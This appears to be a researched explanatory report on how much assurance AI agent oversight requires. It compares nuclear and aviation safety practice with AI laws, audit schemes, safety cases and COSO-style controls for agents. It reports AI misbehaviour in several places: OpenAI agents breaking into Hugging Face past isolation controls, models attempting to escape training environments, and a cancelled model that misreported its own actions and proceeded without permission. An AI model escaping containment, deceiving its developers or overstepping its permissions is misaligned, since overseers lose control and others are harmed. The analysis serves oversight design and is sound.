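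Let σ be the standard deviation of the measurement error. If errors follow a bell curve, an alarm set at 1.645σ will be false 5% of the time. To be detected 90% of the time, a loss must be another 1.282σ above the alarm, so the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is

1.645σ + 1.282σ ≈ 2.93σ

Detecting 8 kg this reliably requires σ to be no more than about 2.7 kg. That is easy in a small laboratory but very hard in a large plant. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, a standard the IAEA has used for such plants. The table compares one yearly balance with twelve monthly ones, assuming independent monthly errors and negligible errors in measuring the stock.

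| | One yearly balance | Twelve monthly balances |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error (σ) | 80 kg | 6.7 kg |
| Shortfall that raises an alarm | 132 kg | 11 kg |
| Loss detected 90% of the time | 234 kg | 19.5 kg |
| Chance of detecting a sudden 8 kg loss | 6% | 33% |
| Chance of a false alarm during the year | 5% | 46% |

With a yearly balance, inspectors are hardly more likely to raise an alarm when 8 kg is missing than when nothing is. Checking every month helps detect a sudden theft, but also produces a false alarm in almost half of years. A thief who took the 8 kg in twelve equal monthly parts would raise the chance of an alarm each month only from 5% to about 6%.

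In 2003 Japan reported that its reprocessing plant at Tokai was short 206 kg of plutonium, or about 25 significant quantities, after 25 years of operation. Officials later attributed 147 kg to waste and radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained. The accounts alone could not rule out theft, although the shortfall was not evidence of it.

In 2005 a discrepancy in the nuclear material accounts at Sellafield, in England, helped operators discover that a pipe had been leaking for months. About 83 cubic metres of acid containing about 160 kg of plutonium had escaped. The acid collected in a sealed concrete cell lined with steel, which prevented a disaster and allowed the operators to recover it.

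IAEA inspectors therefore supplement accounting with seals on containers and cameras in storage areas, while the state is responsible for guards and locks. A broken seal gives inspectors a reason to investigate even when the balance looks normal.

### Fukushima: the wave that managers postponed

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the plant, whose defences were designed for a wave of 5.7 metres. This one wave disabled most of the emergency generators and much of the electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down.

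In 2008, engineers at the plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. Managers questioned the estimate, asked for more study and postponed protective work. Zheng and colleagues blame a "safety myth", the belief that a plant was safe if it complied with the rules. The rules gave too little weight to rare natural disasters, and compliance discouraged people from thinking about the remaining risk.

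The Fukushima accident also showed that regulators had defined harm too narrowly. American and international goals focused on deaths from radiation. The accident caused few direct radiation injuries, but more than 150,000 people left their homes, and some towns stayed empty for years. The NRC's advisory committee had discussed the loss of farmland and water supplies in 1980 but proposed no limit for it. Japan's regulator now has an interim goal that limits releases of radioactive caesium.

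One accident does not refute an estimated frequency. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or severely damaged five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. At the American benchmark of one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, we would expect about two accidents in that time, and three or more about a third of the time. The record is therefore compatible with the benchmark, but also with a rate several times higher or lower. The record at Fukushima itself is more damaging, because TEPCO had a specific warning and did not act on it in time.

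### The Boeing 737 MAX: the wrong severity class

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

The rule against catastrophic single failures should have prevented this design, but it did not apply because Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. Boeing based that classification on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within a few seconds. US accident investigators found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond when the sensor fault also set off other alarms.

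Boeing had also changed the program during development. The original version moved the tail by up to 0.6 degrees in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. A later version could move it by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, and could do so again after the pilot had corrected it. Although this change looked harmless, it made the old severity class much harder to defend.

After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months after that estimate. The revised software compares readings from both sensors, activates only once for each event and cannot overpower the pilot.

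The regulator had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that this created conflicts of interest and that Boeing had withheld important information. A severity scale gives weak protection if the company that classifies a failure would also have to pay for a stricter classification.

### What AI developers lack

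Engineers know most of the ways a pump or a valve can fail, and have decades of records of how often each failure occurs. No such records exist for AI agents, partly because developers replace models within months. Before July 2026, OpenAI had little basis for estimating the probability that hundreds of its agents would organise an attack on another company, so a figure such as one in a million would have been a guess.

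The other large difference is independent licensing. The NRC can refuse to let a reactor start, and aviation authorities can ground every aircraft of one type, but an American company can deploy a new AI agent without a comparable licence. Licensing depends on capable staff, and FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that an NRC commissioner told Congress in May 2026 that the agency was losing its most experienced people. The agency insists that its reviews remain independent.

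Fleet arithmetic can be applied to agents even without such records. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a year and wants catastrophes to be as rare as core damage would be in an American reactor fleet that just met the benchmark. It can accept at most one catastrophe in about 106 million sessions. Nagaraj and Lee's limit of one in 1,000 is about 100,000 times looser, which might be reasonable for a mistaken payment but would be absurd for a harm as serious as a meltdown.

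The rule against single failures also applies to AI agents, because nobody needs to know an agent's failure rate to see that one mistake could delete the only copy of a database. A second agent running on the same model may be a poor backup because it could make the same mistake, just as one flood can disable two generators. An agent that gains a new permission, as MCAS gained authority at low speed, may belong in a more serious class even if its code has hardly changed.

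Unlike a pump, an AI agent can look for a way around a control, or follow the instructions of an attacker who has found one. Component failure rates are of little use in estimating this risk, and the NRC did not try to quantify the risk of sabotage. The safeguards on plutonium are a closer model, because inspectors assume that somebody may be trying to deceive them and do not expect the accounts to reveal every theft.

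## What level of assurance do AI laws and audit schemes ask for?

In 2024, Senator Scott Wiener's California bill, SB 1047, required "reasonable assurance" from AI developers against catastrophe, a term also used in standards for company accounts and nuclear reactors. Wiener changed the wording about two weeks before the state Assembly passed the bill. Later laws and audit schemes differ in which harms they cover, how sure a developer must be of preventing them, and who checks.

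### How SB 1047 changed

SB 1047 applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, or more than $10 million to modify. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) explains that the bill was meant to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing more than $500 million in damage. Developers had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut down every copy of the model under their control, and hire an outside auditor each year.

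The earlier text required reasonable assurance that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk of such harm. It therefore allowed some risk. Wiener had added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

On 15 August 2024 he replaced the phrase with "reasonable care" and made many other changes. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* summarizes the main ones. Nathan Calvin, who wrote it, worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

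| | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Civil penalties | Possible for unsafe practices before any harm | Only for harm, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| Developer's declaration of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | Under the ordinary law on false documents |
| Main regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
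| Rules for auditors | Optional guidance | Binding regulations, with penalties for knowingly false reports |
| Safety protocols and audit reports | Sent to the regulator | Published, with sensitive parts removed |

The amendments made the bill stricter for auditors and more open to the public, but more lenient for developers.

### Assurance about an outcome and care in conduct

Reasonable care is a standard for the developer's conduct, so a developer can meet it without knowing enough about its model to have reasonable assurance. Suppose a developer spends six months running every test that experts recommend and still can't tell whether its model could help somebody build a weapon. It has probably taken reasonable care in testing, but it doesn't have reasonable assurance, so under the earlier text it would have had to wait to release the model. The two standards would lead to the same result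 only if a court decided that no reasonable developer would release a model it understood so poorly.

Cost matters more directly under reasonable care than under reasonable assurance. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a $2 million test would remove a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 billion cyberattack. The expected loss is $1 million, so under Hand's formula the developer may skip the test. Courts don't apply the formula mechanically, and a jury might take a harsher view after a real attack. Under reasonable assurance, the developer would first have to decide whether it could be confident enough in the model without the test.

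Neither standard makes a developer liable for every disaster. A developer with good evidence that its model was safe could have met the earlier standard and still been wrong, just as an auditor can do proper work and miss a fraud.

Calvin defended the change by arguing that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. He added that reasonable care is the most common standard in tort law, the law on compensating people for injuries. Under the amended bill, a court would have considered how well the developer had investigated the risks and the quality of its safety protocol.

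His first reason can also support the opposite conclusion. If developers can't predict what their models will do, a duty of care lets them release a model after a careful but inconclusive investigation, and the public bears the remaining risk. A duty of assurance would have put the burden of that uncertainty on developers by making them wait. But the wait might never have ended, because tests cannot establish very low failure rates and nobody had agreed what other evidence would be enough.

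### Anthropic, the critics and the veto

The change in enforcement probably mattered more than the change in standard. Before the amendments, California's attorney general could have sued a developer for negligent safety practices, but afterwards he would have had to wait until critical harm was imminent or had happened. Brookings calls this the most significant amendment and reports that Anthropic asked for it.

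In a letter to Wiener in July 2024, Anthropic argued that the industry was still working out the best safety practices, so the bill should focus on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. After the amendments, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". Andrews quotes the letter in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. Anthropic was right that best practices were unsettled, but it also stood to gain from lighter enforcement. A penalty after a catastrophe deters a developer only up to the value of what it owns, and it can't undo the harm.

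Some critics had wrongly claimed that the bill would require developers to guarantee that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe, which a group of Caltech researchers called "virtually impossible". Brookings points out that the text at that time explicitly did not require certainty, and suspects that the misunderstanding contributed to the removal of the phrase "reasonable assurance". That standard was probably more demanding than reasonable care, which courts have applied for hundreds of years, so Brookings expected the amended bill to produce less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty.

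Other objections had little to do with the level of assurance. Andrews reports that Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which support freely available models, complained that the bill's definitions were vague and that its computing thresholds would soon be obsolete. OpenAI wanted the federal government, rather than the states, to regulate AI safety. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, arguing that society does not let drug or aircraft companies "grade their own homework".

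Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people used a model in a high-risk setting. He did not base the veto on the choice between "reasonable assurance" and "reasonable care", and no court had to interpret either phrase.

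### Laws that require disclosure

Newsom then convened experts to propose a replacement. In September 2025 he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision; or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

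California's SB 53 sets no level of confidence that a developer must reach. The developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it became law, legislators prescribed no particular standard for these disclosures. A developer may not make materially false statements about its risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

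The law also requires little checking. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the full set of duties. Developers must send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

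The threshold for reporting an incident is high. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. According to the committee's description of the law, such an attack would be a critical safety incident only if a model had deceived its developer to get around controls, the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk, and it had happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A law meant to prevent disasters needs to require reports of warning signs before anyone is hurt, and this definition would exclude many of them.

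In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how it complies with SB 53. The framework covers released models and, only "in some cases", internal models, where the risk comes from a model that circumvents oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of an internal research model.

New York's RAISE Act also relies on published safety protocols and incident reports. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

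The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may choose to sign, covers a wider range of harm. It deals with "systemic" risks, which the EU's AI Act defines to include large-scale effects on public health, safety, security and fundamental rights, with no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. Signatories must decide in advance how much of each risk is acceptable and judge whether their model stays within that limit. Similarly, under COSO, managers choose their own risk tolerance and then design controls to meet it. The code requires more than disclosure, but two developers could set very different limits.

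American banks have less to guide them when they use agents, because regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk.

### Internal audit for the board

The European code's eighth commitment requires a developer to assign responsibility for checking whether its risk management is adequate, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The code doesn't say who should do the checking. An *internal audit function* could do it. This is a team of auditors that works for the company but reports to the board instead of to the executives whose work it examines.

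*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that boards need an internal audit team because their outside members work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. If a chief risk officer reported that a model had passed its safety tests, the head of internal audit would tell the board how far to trust that report, and might point out that the people who ran the tests had also built the model. Internal auditors could also check whether the company keeps its promise to pause development when its safeguards are inadequate. Pausing is expensive, so staff have a strong incentive to decide the safeguards are good enough.

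Schuett concedes that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it helps only if individual auditors recognise bad practice. He does not set a level of confidence that auditors should reach.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more detailed design that does use the accountants' terms. Under this design, an audit report should normally give reasonable assurance. Auditors can give limited assurance if they have less time or access, for example in a rapid review of six to eight weeks after an unexpected incident.

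Gomez and colleagues make reasonable assurance more concrete by listing evidence that an auditor could collect:

- To test a safety framework, the auditor looks for occasions when it stopped or substantially changed a release.
- To test the company's risk limits, which might include zero tolerance for help with biological weapons, the auditor compares them with what the company actually released.
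- To test whether safety evaluations apply to the product, the auditor uses cryptographic checks to confirm that the company evaluated the same version of the model that it released.

These are good tests because a company can't pass them with well-written policies alone. Investigators found that Equifax, a credit agency that suffered a huge data breach in 2017, had risk registers and incident procedures, but its staff had not fixed a known security flaw. Gomez and colleagues therefore advise auditors to examine the models, the surrounding computer systems and the company's decision-making together.

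Deciding how often to audit is harder. High-risk areas are usually audited once a year, but major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a company might release three between audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest yearly audits for boards and committees, which change slowly, and more frequent or automated checks of models. They prefer a permanent head of internal audit who can bring in outside specialists, because the company's own staff can see secrets it would not share with outsiders.

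### The four AI Assurance Levels

Outsiders have little reason to trust a developer's own team, however independent it is. External auditors could give outsiders more confidence if developers let the auditors see enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to show how much an auditor has verified and how much it has taken on trust. The paper's cost and date estimates are rough.

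| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor does | Cost | Feasible when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Tests for dangerous capabilities over a few weeks or months; interviews key staff | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the systems' inner workings; samples of training logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents | Repeats some of the company's own tests over several months; checks that the audited model is the one in use | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
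| AAL-3, high | Full access to every model, training data, and relevant internal messages | Monitors the company continuously for years; reviews major decisions as managers make them | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records from the company's computing hardware; access for several independent teams | Makes unannounced inspections; tests hardware for tampering; tries to defeat its own checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

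The dates for the two highest levels assume that companies and governments start investing soon. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

An assurance level describes how confident the auditor is in its conclusion, not how safe the company is. For example, an AAL-4 audit could establish beyond serious doubt that a company's safeguards are poor.

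At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that it found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This conclusion is worded negatively, like limited assurance in accounting, and has the same weakness, because the auditor largely accepts what the company says and would probably miss deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on its own evidence and can discover that a company published only its most favourable test results. But it still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it and that the parts it hasn't examined resemble those it has.

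An accountant would not call either of these reasonable assurance, because that has to cover fraud as well as honest mistakes. The closest match is AAL-3, which should detect most concealment and reach a conclusion that is "highly likely to be true". If that comparison is right, investors have long expected a level of assurance about company accounts that was not yet available for the safety of AI developers.

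Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because an accurate report about one product can mislead. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-known model while a riskier one is in use inside the company.
- The company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit.
- Two components are safe separately but dangerous together, as when an agent combines a harmless model with powerful tools.
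- The public product is secure, but thieves can reach the stored model behind it.

The July 2026 attack is an example of the first. Readers of an AAL-1 audit of ChatGPT would have learned almost nothing about the research model involved.

The assurance levels do not specify how much risk is acceptable. Brundage and colleagues say that audits need meaningful safety standards to measure companies against. Without them, even an excellent auditor can report only whether a company did what it promised.

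### Safety cases

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation often have to present the whole argument for their design in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer divides a main claim into smaller claims and provides evidence for each. A reviewer can then see which evidence the conclusion depends on.

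The word "acceptably" does not specify how much confidence is enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

On 28 September 2026, two months after discovering its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed requiring safety documentation to continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

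The proposal covers how developers train, contain and monitor their models, but not the use of a model after training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, attack their own isolated environments to find weaknesses, and keep agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level at which training must stop.

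*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI has proposed having several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review each safety case. Any one of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

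The automatic pause is an improvement. Knight Capital lacked one in 2012, and OpenAI's staff had received several warnings before the July attack. The veto is weaker protection than it sounds because everyone who holds one works for the company that wants the model, whereas nuclear and aviation regulators don't lose a sale when they refuse a licence.

A safety case can't depend on tests alone. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI claims that no agent in a training run can reach the internet, and its own models have tried to escape 10,000 times without success. If those attempts were independent and typical of what agents would try, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than about one attempt in 3,300 succeeds. In a run with 30,000 agents that each try once, about nine could still get out. To support a stronger claim, the company needs evidence about the design, such as proof that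 the machines have no connection to the outside world.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI calls it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access and says it has separated the training computers from the internet. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release to customers. Reviewers judge whether all the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach, but the company gives no failure rate that would count as sufficient. Its internal safety advisers "may" look at these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them.

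There is some evidence that OpenAI's reviews can stop a release. The company had already cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been less honest in tests than its predecessor about what it had done, and had gone ahead with tasks without asking permission. An internal auditor would look for this kind of decision, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as part of the normal course of business. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that safety cases of this kind would be enough, but thought they would be far better than existing practice if the company carried them out in full. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form a joint standards body by early 2027.

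By December 2026, OpenAI was proposing that every developer show it has adequate safeguards before its models cross each agreed capability threshold. For the first threshold, the evidence would mainly concern whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. The company left open who would enforce the thresholds and what role governments might play. It suggested basing the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements in reasoning. OpenAI used internal code to calculate the figures it published, so outsiders cannot verify them.

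## Which agent actions can be left to controls that tolerate error?

Most of these laws and schemes apply to the companies that develop AI. A retailer that wants an agent to handle its refunds must largely decide for itself what the agent may do alone. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (February 2026) offers some help by applying the five components of the 2013 framework to generative AI, including agents.

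### COSO's advice on generative AI

A generative model's answers are probabilistic and can be wrong even when stated confidently, so COSO advises companies to treat each output as a claim that needs validating and to match the amount of human review to the risk. Because automation can also repeat a mistake rapidly, controls should keep small errors from spreading into later steps.

One of COSO's examples is an agent that reconciles accounts. The agent posts a match to the ledger by itself only if its confidence exceeds a threshold that the company has validated and the match breaks no company policy. It sends everything else to a person, with enough context to judge. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and staff then sample the new postings for accuracy. COSO also warns of "threshold creep", which can lead a company to automate too much.

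This is a sensible design for bookkeeping. Suppose the agent posts 9,000 items a month by itself and gets 0.2% of them wrong. Eighteen wrong entries then reach the ledger each month, and an accountant can reverse each one after finding it. But the design depends on the confidence score, and Rabanser and colleagues found that recent agents were not noticeably better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures on general research tasks. The company therefore has to test the threshold on items whose correct match it already knows. The agent would have to match about 1,500 of them without an error for the company to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.2%.

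COSO also distinguishes between a manager who approves a posting after looking only at the AI's output and an employee who repeats the match, for every item or a sample. A company might call both "human review", but only the manager is relying on the AI. The manager's approval therefore requires stronger evidence that the AI works.

COSO thinks the meaning of "control failure" may also have to change. Auditors traditionally count skipped checks, but a model can check every invoice and still get some wrong. COSO expects companies to set acceptable ranges for several measures, such as accuracy, bias, security and data leaks.

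Putting leaks on the same list as accuracy is odd, because a company can correct a wrong entry but can't take back a leak. COSO has no separate rule for irreversible harm. It tells companies to consider the effect of an error, how fast the harm could spread and how hard it is to detect, but not whether anyone can undo the harm.

COSO's examples deal unevenly with actions that can't be undone. In one, a legal team uses AI to find termination clauses in contracts. When a supplier's update makes the software less accurate, the team restores the old version within 24 hours, but this would not revive a contract that the company had cancelled in the meantime. In another, an AI assistant puts unpublished product plans into draft emails to customers, and the company requires human review before anyone sends the assistant's drafts outside. Prevention is the right response because a leak can't be reversed,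 though COSO does not give that reason.

### The case for familiar controls

COSO assumes that companies can adapt their existing controls to AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They think discussions of AI control focus too much on the extremes of training a model to make safe decisions itself and having a person approve everything it does. Universal approval removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer starts approving actions without properly checking them or the company loses business to a less careful competitor.

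Engineers have many methods between these extremes. Monitoring alerts a person when a system behaves unexpectedly. A circuit breaker automatically stops a system that crosses a safety limit. Knight Capital had no control that did this. Under the rule of *least privilege*, each user or program gets only the access its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor add that an agent would have to perform reliably in less important work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions, and that existing financial controls and safety rules would add protection. They expect much of the pressure to control agents to come from the market, because a badly controlled agent makes too many errors to be worth using.

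Narayanan and Kapoor also describe where their argument might fail. They think competition could push companies to neglect safety, but that regulation of each industry can deal with this. If one company's agent controlled almost every consumer device, a single failure could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and the company's later bankruptcy would not make up for the loss. They leave out military AI. Their optimism also depends on AI systems not becoming much more capable than people who use AI themselves.

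The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues mainly against that last assumption. The group, which forecasts very rapid progress in AI, agrees that ordinary controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability and might work indefinitely if it stayed there, but it expects AI to go far beyond that level. It compares the problem to computer security, where a good password is enough against ordinary criminals but not against a national intelligence service. An organisation facing an intelligence service also has to worry about whether its own staff are loyal.

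The AI Futures Project also argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and believes that most of this use bypassed their institutions. A hospital's controls cannot limit AI that the hospital doesn't know about. COSO calls such use "shadow AI" and advises companies to look for it regularly.

Other critics partly agree with Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum essay, accepts that their policy conclusions may be right but rejects their view that controlling AI requires no technical breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, responds to a critic who thinks AI's economic effects look normal so far but its dangers may justify restricting what companies release. Narayanan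 and Kapoor prefer measures that make society more resilient.

A company can't assume that a familiar control will work. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that isolation failed in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. But a shop's refund agent needs far less ability and access than the models in that hacking test. The two camps disagree mainly about later systems, and neither gives a reason to remove spending limits from a 2026 refund agent. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend making actions reversible, so their case is weaker for irreversible actions.

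### A million refunds a year

Suppose a retailer's agent handles a million refunds a year at $40 each, and 0.5% of them are wrong. The company loses 5,000 × $40, or $200,000. If a clerk who earns $30 an hour spent three minutes checking each refund, the checks would take 50,000 hours and cost $1.5 million. The company should accept most of the errors and make sure they stay small.

A first control might be a cap of $100 per refund. The payment system has to enforce the cap, because the agent may ignore or misunderstand an instruction. With this cap, 5,000 wrong refunds would cost at most $500,000.

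That cap does not limit the number of refunds. An agent stuck in a loop that paid $100 ten times a second would lose $3.6 million an hour, so the company also needs a cap on total refunds per day. Ordinary refunds average about $110,000 a day, so this cap could be $150,000. Someone who does not run the agent could raise it for the busy weeks after Christmas. If a fault begins during the day and a clerk finds it that evening, the company can lose no more than $150,000. The cap should apply to the bank account rather than to each agent, because ten copies of the agent, each with its own cap, could lose $1.5 million in a day.

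A thief could still stay below the cap and take $30,000 a day, or $900,000 in a month. *Reconciliation* makes this much harder. Every night, a program compares each refund with an order, a payment and, where the company requires one, a returned item. It can find duplicate refunds, refunds larger than the original price, and refunds to a card that was never charged. It can't check whether the agent was right to believe a customer who said a kettle arrived broken.

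A clerk can look for those mistakes by sampling. If the company tolerates an error rate of 1%, 299 refunds without an error would support that limit at 95% confidence, by the formula auditors use. But an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would make at least one error in 78% of such samples, so a good agent would usually fail. If the clerk instead checks 2,500 refunds and the company accepts up to 16 errors, the good agent passes about 87% of the time, and an agent with a 1% error rate passes less than 5% of the time. Each of these larger samples takes 125 hours and costs $3,750, so monthly samples would cost only $45,000 a year.

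Some mistakes hurt customers instead of the company. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses $40, and reconciliation doesn't reveal the error because there was no payment. The clerk therefore also has to sample refusals, and customers need a person they can appeal to. With these additions, the company can reasonably leave ordinary refunds to the agent.

### Adding transfers and deletions

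Suppose the retailer also lets the agent pay suppliers by irrevocable bank transfer and delete customer records. The agent makes 2,000 transfers a year, averaging $50,000, and still gets 0.5% of them wrong. Ten wrong transfers of average size would cost $500,000, two and a half times the loss on refunds. But without a limit on transfer size, one of the ten could empty an account that holds $20 million, and the nightly reconciliation would find the error only after the money had gone.

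An error rate is even less informative for deletions, because it counts commands and not the records they destroy. One command can delete one customer or three million. Suppose the agent issues 200 commands a year that affect the whole database, and any wrong one erases it for good. At a 0.5% error rate, the chance of losing the database within a year is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To reduce that chance to one in 10,000, the agent's error rate would have to fall to about one in 2 million commands, which is one ten-thousandth of its error rate on refunds. Showing this would take about 6 million tests without a failure.

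It is much easier to take the permission away. Nagaraj and Lee, whose theorem covers harm that is both irreversible and larger than the company's limit, give designers two options for such actions. The agent never holds the permission, or the action goes through a separate path that involves no agent and has its own authorisation. The retailer might divide the work like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Who carries it out |
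|---|---|---|
| Refund of up to $100 | Often, and it can absorb the loss | The agent, within the daily cap |
| Refund above $100 | Sometimes | The agent proposes it and a clerk approves it |
| Transfer to a supplier | No | The agent drafts it, an ordinary program checks the payee and invoice, and a manager releases it |
| Change to a supplier's bank details | Only until the next payment | Staff, after phoning the supplier |
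| Deletion of a customer record | For 30 days | The agent marks the record, and a separate program erases it later |
| Deletion of backups | No | Staff, with two people approving |

The manager who releases transfers needs a password that the agent can't access. She also has to look at the invoice itself. If she reads only the agent's summary, she is relying on the agent in COSO's sense, and if the agent has misread the invoice, its summary will probably mislead her.

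At five minutes each, 2,000 approvals take about 167 hours a year, while checking every refund would take 50,000 hours. The company has time to review transfers carefully partly because it no longer tries to review everything.

### Two ways to rank agents

A company with one agent can make a table like this by hand, but a bank with hundreds of agents needs a rule for which to examine first. Nagaraj and Lee propose a register that ranks agents by their autonomy (the number of steps they take between human checks), the reversibility of their actions, and their reach. An agent that makes irreversible payments with little review belongs in a different tier from one that drafts internal memos, even if both use the same model. The company must validate an agent again when it moves to a new version of its model.

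Nagaraj and Lee would have the finance department set the limit for lost money and the privacy or security office set the limit for exposed data. Neither could decide alone to accept more leaked records in exchange for lower financial losses, so a risk committee or the board would decide such trade-offs. Some limits would be absolute, with no trade-offs allowed.

A company that turns the register into a score could give the same score to very different agents. Nagaraj and Lee write the three factors as a product but provide no scale. Suppose the company rates each factor from 1 to 5, with 5 the most dangerous. A memo-writing agent that works unattended might score 5 × 1 × 2, or 10. An agent that makes irreversible transfers, with a person checking every step, might score 1 × 5 × 2, which is also 10. The second score is low only because of the checks, and it will be wrong as soon as the reviewer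 stops reading carefully. Nagaraj and Lee's separate rule on prevention would still apply to the transfers, but someone who looked only at the scores could miss them.

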